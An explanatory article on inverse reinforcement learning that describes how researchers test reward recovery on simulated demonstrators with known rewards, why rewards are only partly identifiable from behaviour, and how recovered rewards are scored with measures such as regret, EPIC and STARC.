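# Testing inverse reinforcement learning on simulated demonstrators with a known reward: what the results show about recovering real preferences

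## What is a reward recovery test, and why do researchers use one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the paths of cars through traffic or the movements of a robot arm. The output is a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent values it. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour is recorded.

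Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, give the example of a freeway entry ramp. From recorded trajectories of cars, an engineer can try to infer the safety and speed preferences of a typical driver who is about to merge. Suppose the result is that this driver cares three times as much about a safe gap as about a saved second. The engineer has nothing to check this result against, because no instrument measures a driver's reward function, and a driver's answers to a questionnaire are also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

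Researchers therefore usually test IRL methods on a demonstrator they built themselves. They write a reward function, have a program act on it, give the resulting behaviour to the method and check whether the method recovers the reward they wrote. This is called a reward recovery test, and it is useful because researchers can compare the method's output with the known reward. But much of the interest in IRL is in learning what people want, and the demonstrator in the test is a program, which raises the question of what success on the test implies about people.

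### Decision processes and the reverse problem

IRL describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model it takes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The easiest MDP to picture is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. The squares are the states, and the actions are moving left, right, up, or down, or staying put. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action, and they can include a chance that the agent doesn't move as it chose to. On the 10×10 board in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013), for example, the agent goes where it chose to go with probability 0.65, stays where it is with probability 0.15, and moves in a random direction with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities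 depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

The reward function r(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, though on many boards it depends only on the square. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.81 now.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward, while IRL infers a reward from a policy or from a sample of the behaviour it produces. Copying the policy would be simpler, but a copied policy fits only the board it came from, whereas someone who has the reward can compute a new policy when a wall moves. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this case in 2000, calling the reward function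 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

### Three models of behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption, called the behaviour model, about how rewards produce behaviour. A driver who brakes late may enjoy speed or have slow reflexes, and the recording looks the same either way. Most work in the field uses one of three behaviour models.

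The oldest is optimality. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over b of Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, b runs over the actions available there, and E is the average over the transition dynamics. An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q. This model doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single mistaken action rules out every reward under which that action is suboptimal.

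A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

The constant β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. For example, an agent might stand in a corridor one square wide, with a goal two squares to its right that gives a reward of 1 on arrival and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9, staying put 0.81 and going left 0.729. An optimal agent always goes right. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 goes right 63% of the time, stays put 26% and goes left 11%. At β = 50 it goes right about 99% of the time, and at β = 1 it chooses the three actions almost equally often.

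The third model is maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The demonstrator in this model maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the word "causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. The resulting policy is:

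P(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / ε)

V(s) = ε · log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / ε)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The temperature ε plays the role of 1/β, so the first line has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but Q is different. A Boltzmann-rational agent values its options as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will still make errors. In the maximum causal entropy model, the values already include the later randomness and the bonus for it. With ε = 0.1, a square that offers only two moves worth 0.9 each has a value of about 0.97, compared with 0.9 in the optimal model. Such a demonstrator tends to favour places with several good onward moves, and inverse methods that assume different rules will interpret the same detour differently.

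### The test, step by step

*Gridworld navigation* (2026), part of the documentation for the software package econirl, describes an ordinary recovery test on an 8×8 board. The test's settings show what each step involves.

1. Choose a reward. The econirl board has three known weights: −0.1 as a penalty per step, 10 for reaching the goal and 0.1 on a distance term. The discount factor is 0.95.
2. Make a demonstrator for that reward. With 64 states, five actions and no slipping, a computer can plan the policy exactly. In larger environments researchers train an agent by reinforcement learning instead.
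3. Record trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The econirl test uses 500 runs of 20 steps, all starting in the top-left corner. The runs are short on purpose, because an agent that has reached the goal stays there and generates no further information.
4. Hide the reward. The inverse method gets the trajectories and often the transition dynamics and the discount factor too.
5. Run the inverse method, which searches for a reward that would explain the trajectories if its behaviour model were true.
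6. Compare the inferred reward with the chosen one, either directly or by training a new agent on the inferred reward and watching what it does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports a test on a larger board, a 16×16 gridworld, in which the true and recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85. This measure treats each reward as a long list of numbers and compares the directions in which the two lists point. A perfect match scores 1, and a random reward would score around 0. The two rewards gave the same best action on 94% of squares, all but about 15 of the 256.

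This score is good, but the conditions were generous. The method received the complete optimal policy, which gives the right action for every square on the board, including squares that a real traveller might never visit. Nobody observing a person has information this complete. The actions also matched better than the rewards did, which is possible because many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

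### Ng and Russell's experiments

The practice goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers to offer methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed using inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines skilled behaviour by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the demonstrators were optimal.

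Their central result is a test for whether a given reward makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the policy takes action 1 in every state (relabelling the actions state by state makes this true of any fixed policy). Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, P_a the matrix under some other action a, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

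(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values that the states have for an agent that keeps following the policy. The inequality then requires that action 1 leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to. Since R enters only linearly, a standard optimisation technique, linear programming, can search for rewards that satisfy the condition.

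A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it too, which is useless. So Ng and Russell added two preferences, as The Gradient explains: the best action should beat the runner-up by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small, with a penalty that pushes most of them to exactly zero. (The second preference happens to suit a test board on which only one square pays.)

They then tried the algorithms on problems with rewards they had set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, describes the three set-ups. The first is a 5×5 grid where the agent walks from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The method is given the policy and the dynamics and has to find the reward. The second is the "mountain car", a car that has to reach the top of a hill, with a true reward of −1 per step until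 it arrives. The inferred reward could depend only on the car's position and had to be a sum of 26 bell-shaped curves. The third is a continuous version of the grid, in which the true reward is 1 inside a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere, and the method has to work from sampled trajectories.

Other researchers adopted both the problem and the test design. The 2013 paper with the slippery board credits Ng and Russell for the benchmark and uses the same procedure of simulating an agent that follows the optimal solution, sampling its movements, and hiding the reward from the learner.

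### A current example

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, still judge a method by whether it recovers a reward they already know. Many IRL methods propose a reward, train an agent on it, compare the agent with the demonstrator, adjust the reward and repeat. The 2026 method replaces this slow loop with a single pass.

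The method first fits a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise step by step into actions like the demonstrator's. This model gives the slope of the log-probability of an action, which is the direction in which a small change would make the action more typical of the demonstrator. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability equals (Q − V)/ε, and V does not depend on the action, so this slope is the slope of Q divided by ε. Matching the slopes recovers Q up to an unknown amount for each state. A second stage estimates that amount by requiring values to be consistent from one state to the next and zero once a task has ended. The last stage subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward. The derivation holds only if the demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, which Chen and colleagues assume.

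They tested the method in simulation on mazes of three sizes (PointMaze), a robot arm doing four chores in a kitchen (Franka Kitchen), a robot hand manipulating a pen (Adroit Hand Pen) and an agent pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T). For the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new agent on the recovered reward and counted how often it reached the goal or how many chores it finished. For the pen and the block, they checked whether the recovered reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones. For all tasks, they also computed the correlation between the recovered reward and the environment's own reward over the same states and actions. The averages were 0.77 for Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and 0.85 for Spearman's, which compares only their rankings. The best averages among eight rival methods were 0.69 and 0.76.

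A recovered reward's correlation with the true reward does not always match how well an agent trained on it performs. On the smallest maze, the recovered reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the true one, and an agent trained on it reached the goal in 98% of attempts. On the largest maze, the correlation was 0.84, but the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts. The recovered reward may not be the only cause, because a large maze is harder to learn under any reward, but the correlation alone would not have revealed the drop in success.

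The demonstrators varied. In the mazes, a planner chose waypoints and a simple controller steered towards them, according to the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* page. The pen data came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as de Lazcano records in *Expert*. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) describes the kitchen data as human teleoperation, which means that people steered the robot. The environment still supplies a "true" reward for the kitchen, but that reward is a score for the chores. Nobody knows whether the operators were maximising it or were also trying to avoid wrist strain and finish early. A high correlation there shows that the method recovered the task, but not that it recovered what the operators wanted.

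Chen and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tested how much their method depends on its baseline, an assumption about how the demonstrator would act if no reward were at stake. They could not verify which policies had produced the robot-manipulation data, so they used simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks and generated the demonstrations from trained agents. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises reward plus entropy, much as the inverse method assumes its demonstrators do. Even so, the choice of baseline affected the results. On the hopping task, agents trained on the recovered reward earned an average of 3,414 points with one baseline and 3,868 with the other, compared with 4,098 for the demonstrator. On the swimming task, the first baseline did better, with 285 points compared with 208 for the second and 316 for the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues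 fixed the baseline in advance each time, and they note that demonstrations alone cannot in general separate an unknown baseline from the reward.

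## Which rewards can be recovered from behaviour at all?

Suppose a diner always orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta. If the diner always picks the best option, soup must be worth at least as much as the other two. But the orders don't show whether the diner prefers salad to pasta. Rewards of 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 0 for pasta fit the record, and so do 3, 0 and 2, or 300, 299 and 298. Observing more orders of soup from the same menu would not rule out any of these.

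Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data from a demonstrator who fits the behaviour model would single it out, and only partially identifiable if a set of rewards would still fit the data. The all-zero reward that passed Ng and Russell's test was an early sign of the problem. Later work has measured how large the set is, and therefore how much a method can reasonably be expected to recover in a test.

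### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Researchers usually describe the set of rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour by listing the changes to a reward that leave that behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives such lists for all three standard behaviour models. Three kinds of change matter most.

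Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal agent acts the same way whether the reward for reaching the goal is 1 or 1,000, as long as all other rewards are scaled by the same factor.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Let the reward depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and let Φ be any function that gives each state a number (zero for states that end the run). The shaped reward is:

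R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step, when discounting has shrunk it by the same factor γ, so the two terms cancel. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change.

For example, an agent lives in town or on the coast, and at each step it can stay or move. Its original reward is 1 for each step it stays on the coast and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 0 for the town and 10 for the coast.

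| Step | Original reward | Original Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In town, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| In town, move to the coast | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| On the coast, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On the coast, move to town | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

Under one reward, the agent enjoys living on the coast, while under the other it gets nothing from living there but loves arriving and hates leaving. Yet under both rewards, moving beats staying by 0.9 in town, and staying beats moving by 1.9 on the coast. All three behaviour models depend only on these gaps, so the two agents behave identically.

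The third change, redistribution over next states, arises when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with even odds. Rewards of 1 for both states average 1, and so do rewards of 100 for one and −98 for the other. An agent that maximises its expected reward behaves the same under both. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. This ambiguity disappears if the researcher assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, as many papers do.

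### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

When the demonstrator is optimal, other changes to the reward besides these three are undetectable from its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that its policy cannot reveal any change that keeps the best actions best and the others worse, by whatever margin. When the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows a maximum causal entropy policy, only shaping and redistribution are undetectable.

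| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same behaviour | Different error rates |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Redistribution over next states | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Making a bad action worse | Same behaviour | Different error rates |

The noisy demonstrators reveal more because they make large errors less often than small ones. If the diner were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and ordered soup 67% of the time, salad 24% and pasta 9%, an observer could rank all three dishes and work out how much they differ in value. The logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies equals β times the difference in value, so soup is worth about 1 more than salad, and salad about 1 more than pasta.

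This calculation needs the value of β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who doesn't know how reliable the demonstrator is can't recover the scale either. The calculation also assumes that the noise has exactly the form specified in the model. If a person's mistakes have causes other than small differences in value, the extra information may be false.

Noise also lets the observer see how the agent behaves in more states. An optimal agent that walks straight to its goal never visits the far corner of the board, so the reward there could be almost anything that wouldn't make going there optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, so with unlimited data the observer sees it visit every square it can reach.

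Even so, a good deal of ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact formula for it in the maximum causal entropy model, with a reward that depends on state and action. Take the demonstrator's policy π and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward produces that policy and has those numbers as its values:

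r(s, a) = ε · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

The policy leaves the reward undetermined by one number per state. On a board with 64 squares and five actions, an unrestricted reward consists of 320 numbers. The policy supplies only 256 independent numbers, because the five probabilities on each square must sum to 1, leaving 64 undetermined.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. Economists had met the same problem when using the choices of people and firms to estimate what they want. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite boards to general state and action spaces, so the ambiguity isn't limited to small test problems.

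### Observing the same reward under different conditions

The free numbers exist because behaviour depends on both the immediate reward and the rewards an agent expects later. Changing the discount factor or the dynamics changes how these combine, which can reveal a shaped reward.

For example, suppose the agent in town is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. At γ = 0.9, it mistakenly stays in town 29% of the time with either reward. At γ = 0.5, its behaviour depends on which reward it has. An agent that enjoys living on the coast stays in town 38% of the time, because the benefits of moving come later and count for less. An agent that enjoys arriving stays only 1% of the time, because it gets its 9 points at once.

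Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum causal entropy demonstrators. An observer can recover a reward up to an added constant from the behaviour of two agents that share it but have different discount factors or dynamics, provided that these differ enough. The constant cannot be recovered because, in a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every step does not affect any decision.

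They also ran a numerical example with 10 states, five actions and a randomly generated reward. Given the exact policy of one agent with γ = 0.95, their procedure found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with γ = 0.25, the procedure recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. The first agent's policy did not contain enough information to identify the reward, so more demonstrations from that agent or a better algorithm would not have helped.

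How different is different enough? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into something a computer can check. Both experts have the same reward, so the formula above, written once for each expert, must give the same answer. This yields one linear equation for every state and action, with the two experts' lists of values as the unknowns. Let P_a and P′_a be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. For each action, place the matrices

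(I − γ₁P_a) and (I − γ₂P′_a)

side by side, and stack the results for all actions. With n states the stack has 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack, the number of columns that are truly independent, is 2n − 1.

On a board with 100 squares, two experts with the same discount factor met this condition when the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Two experts also met it when the board was the same and only their discount factors differed.

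A researcher can arrange all these conditions for a simulated demonstrator, but nobody can set a person's discount factor, and two people who face different conditions may also want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as the environment changes, such as a commuter who changes routes during roadworks. This still requires the expert's reward to stay the same throughout.

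### Narrowing the possibilities by assumption

Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward is never identifiable when part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A farmer may love sunny days, for example, but this affects none of the farmer's decisions because the farmer can't change the weather. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case in which every action sends the agent to a random state. Even if the reward in one state is 10 points higher than in the rest, the agent will behave exactly as if all states had the same reward.

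To recover more of the reward, researchers restrict the problem. Kim and colleagues allow any reward over states and actions, but they require deterministic actions, a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the observer can then use the frequencies of whole trajectories to calculate the differences between their total rewards. Whether these differences are enough to work out the rewards for single steps depends on how varied the trajectories are.

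If an agent on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, it alternates between black and white squares. Every trajectory of the same length from the same start then visits the same number of black squares, so a bonus for black squares adds the same amount to each trajectory and can't be detected from the agent's behaviour. If the agent can also stay put, the number of black squares it visits can vary. Cao and colleagues extended this work with a result showing that 15 steps are then enough to recover the reward on an 8×8 board with a start in one corner, where the furthest square is 14 moves away.

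Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the stacked matrices from two experts needed a rank of 799 but had only 552, so the experts' behaviour was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. Under this assumption, the weights could be identified exactly, without the usual unknown constant. Other researchers assume that the reward depends only on the state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward changes only rarely over time or has a low-rank structure.

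In a recovery test, the researcher knows whether such an assumption is true because they wrote the reward. With a person, the assumption is a guess, and the behaviour may fit it even if it is wrong. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) show in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that restricting the reward can also let a tiny error in the estimated dynamics reverse the inferred preference. Suppose an optimal agent chooses a road that leads to the coast with probability 0.51 over one that leads there with probability 0.50, and otherwise both lead to town. If the reward depends only on where the agent is, the agent must like the coast at least as much as the town. An observer who estimates the first probability as 0.49 would conclude that it likes the town at least as much as the coast.

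### Estimating every compatible reward

Metelli and colleagues take another route, which is to estimate the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, each member of the set has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

where V gives each state a value and A is a penalty. The penalty is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. (All three functions may vary from step to step.) The values contribute the same kind of freedom as potential shaping, and the penalties contribute the freedom in the diner's ranking of salad and pasta.

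The set has a definite answer even when the reward does not, so it makes sense to ask how much data a method needs to find it. Metelli and colleagues let the learner sample any action in any state and see where it leads. In the worst case, the number of samples grows in proportion to

(H³ · S · A / ρ²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

Here H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the largest error allowed in any reward (on a scale from −1 to 1) and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Uniform sampling of states and actions comes close to this limit, so cleverer sampling can't do much better in the worst case.

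The version of the bound with fixed dynamics gives a minimum of about 360,000 samples for 64 states, five actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 3% chance of failure. All of these samples are used to learn the dynamics, because this version assumes the demonstrator's policy is known. A recovery test that gives the method the true dynamics and the full policy therefore leaves out a large part of the estimation problem.

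Someone who wants to train an agent eventually has to choose one reward from the set that fits the behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to define one reward in the set, then estimates it. This gives the method a well-defined target, though that reward may not be the demonstrator's own.

### Using the reward in a new environment

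Ng and Russell hoped that an inferred reward would carry over to a changed environment, but this is doubtful if the method may return any of a large set of rewards.

Full identification of the reward is not always necessary. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward consistent with two experts' behaviour produces an optimal policy in a third environment if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a 400-state board where wind pushes the agent. The wind blows independently of the agent, so no number of experts could identify the reward. But after four experts had been observed under different winds, a fifth would not have ruled out any more rewards, and an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a new wind.

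Redistribution over next states is more dangerous. For example, an action might lead to either of two states with equal probability. If the true reward is 1 for both states and the recovered reward is 100 for one and −98 for the other, both rewards average 1. If a change in the environment then shifts the odds to 60:40 in favour of the first state, the true average is still 1 but the recovered average rises to 20.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a recovered reward of this kind can imply any average for the actions whose dynamics have changed.

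The rank condition also assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies, which no finite set of demonstrations provides. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where this matters. There are two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. The two actions have identical effects in the first expert's environment and very slightly different effects in the second's. The rank condition holds, but because the experts have almost no control over which state they end up in, the true reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves the rewarded state when it should stay. It loses about 4.8 points, including the entropy bonus, where collecting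 the reward at every step would total 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The changes to the reward that can't be detected from one expert's behaviour form a flat space, like a plane, and those for the second expert form another. If the two planes are almost parallel, a small error in the data can move the inferred reward a long way along both. For a given error in fitting the experts, the upper bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the planes after the unavoidable constant is set aside. The bound is about 33 times as high at 10 degrees as at 60. In their experiments, one expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the recovered rewards transferred better. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert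 transfers approximately to environments close enough to the original.

### What "recovered" can mean

A recovery test therefore has to state which rewards it will accept as equivalent to the known one. Otherwise, comparing rewards number by number can fail a method that recovered everything that could be learned from the behaviour, as it would have in Cao and colleagues' example with one agent. For this reason, researchers have built reward distances that ignore differences due to scaling, shaping and redistribution. If a method reproduces the exact numbers from one demonstrator in one environment, the extra precision came from an assumption that the test reward happened to satisfy, such as Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that are mostly zero.

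Which rewards count as equivalent depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is to act well on the same board, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a similar standard for games, where the goal is a reward that leads a player to approximately the same best responses as the true one. A reward that has to work under arbitrary new dynamics generally needs to match the true reward up to a constant.

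*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an imitator can succeed with the wrong idea of the demonstrator's preferences, but someone trying to understand the demonstrator can't. Suppose a helper can choose where the agent from the two-state example starts. Under the original reward, starting on the coast is worth 10 and starting in town is worth 9, so the helper should choose the coast. Under the shaped reward, the coast is worth 0 and the town 9, so the helper should choose the town. Watching the agent at γ = 0.9 would never show which choice is right.

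## How is recovery scored, and when does a good score mean little?

Researchers compare the inferred reward with the known one in several ways, and an inferred reward can pass one test and fail another. An agent can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the inferred reward, for instance because the task is easy.

### Correlation with the known reward

The most direct score is the correlation between the recovered and true rewards over a sample of states and actions, like the ones Chen and colleagues reported. Subtracting one reward from the other value by value can be misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward with tiny values differs very little from the same reward with its signs reversed, although the two rank every policy in opposite order. Correlation detects the reversal because it is −1 for such a pair.

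But potential shaping changes the correlation even though it doesn't change behaviour. For the agent that lives in town or on the coast, the Pearson correlation between the original and shaped rewards is 0.02, about what we'd expect from unrelated rewards.

One remedy is to correlate the total rewards of whole runs. This removes the effect of shaping if every long run starts in the same place, but not if the starting points vary. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that shaping can then make any two rewards look almost the same or almost opposite. In the paper's test with an agent moving along a line, a distance based on total rewards, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards.

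### Regret and inverse learning error

Regret is the true reward that an agent loses by acting on the inferred reward:

Regret = J(π_known) − J(π_inferred)

Here J(π) is the average discounted total of the known reward that policy π earns. The first policy is the best one for the known reward, and the second is the best for the inferred reward. A regret of zero means that the second policy earns as much of the known reward as the first in this environment.

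The inverse learning error makes the same comparison from every state and adds up the differences:

ILE = Σ_s |V(s; π_known) − V(s; π_inferred)|

V(s; π) is the known reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) credit this error measure to Choi and Kim (2011) and use it on Frozen Lake, a slippery board with 16 squares. From 50 demonstrations, their algorithm reached an average error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 and 596.7 for two earlier algorithms that approximate the same model. The largest possible error depends on the task, so these numbers can rank methods on Frozen Lake but don't show how the methods would compare on another board.

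Regret can be zero when the inferred reward is wrong. Suppose the diner's true rewards are 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 0 for pasta, and a method infers 3, 0 and 2. An assistant ordering for the diner picks soup under either reward, so the regret is zero. But if the soup runs out, the assistant orders pasta, which is worth 0 to the diner, instead of salad, which is worth 2. The correlation between the two rewards is only 0.14, so in this case measuring correlation would have revealed the error before the soup ran out.

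Gleave and colleagues give the same example with three states in place of the dishes. They also describe a 3×3 board where two rewards have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policies differ, because one of the rewards includes a cliff worth −4, and under that reward the agent does better to take a penalty of 1 and walk further from the edge. A test on the board without slipping would give zero regret for mistaking one reward for the other.

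In environments too large for exact planning, regret also depends on how well the new agent learns.

### Distances that ignore equivalent rewards

Gleave and colleagues wanted a score that needed no trained agent and that treated shaped rewards as equal. Their answer was Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

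The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over them. The second term estimates how good it is to be in s′, and the third does the same for s. If a potential is added to the reward, these averages change by just enough to cancel it. The last term removes constant shifts.

The town and the coast show the cancellation, with all states equally likely and γ = 0.9:

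| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
| In town, move to the coast | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
| On the coast, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.725 |
| On the coast, move to town | 0 | −10 | −0.725 |

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, opposite rewards at 1 and uncorrelated rewards at about 0.71. The two rewards in the table are at distance 0, although their raw correlation was 0.02.

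A small EPIC distance also limits regret, even in an environment with different dynamics. For finite environments, the regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the known reward's numbers, and K grows if the sampled transitions under-represent those that the optimal agents make. The guarantee is real but can be very loose. On a board with 64 squares and five actions, sampling all transitions equally allows K to be as large as 20,480. At γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖R‖ · D is then about 6.5 million.

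EPIC's standard form uses the reward for transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including transitions that the environment doesn't allow. A reward function learned from real trajectories wasn't trained on these impossible transitions, so its values for them may be meaningless, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). That paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws the next states from the environment's dynamics.

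STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, goes further. It removes redistribution over next states as well as shaping, then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that, whenever the inferred reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

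J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here J₁ is the total of the known reward R₁, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. The left side is the loss from switching to the policy that scores higher under the inferred reward. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound expresses the loss as a share of that gap. A matching lower bound guarantees that two rewards that are far apart will rank some pair of policies differently, with a substantial loss from choosing the wrong one.

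EPIC offers no such bound. Two reward functions might assign the same enormous values to impossible transitions but different values to every transition an agent can make. The enormous values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two functions is small.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Changing how the researchers rescaled and compared the rewards lowered the correlation for the EPIC standard form from 0.778 to 0.052.

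In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the STARC distance could only be estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward and its shaped equivalent, whose true distance is 0. The other candidates still ranked in a sensible order, with 1.26 for a reward that included a decoy target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the known reward with its sign reversed. A researcher could use such estimates to tell which of two methods came closer, but the 0.90 on its own would look like a failure.

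STARC can also be stricter than the data justify. It gives the diner's two rewards a distance above zero because they rank always ordering salad and always ordering pasta differently. That is appropriate if the menu may change. But an optimal diner's orders never show which of the two ranks higher, so no method could be sure of reaching zero from the orders alone.

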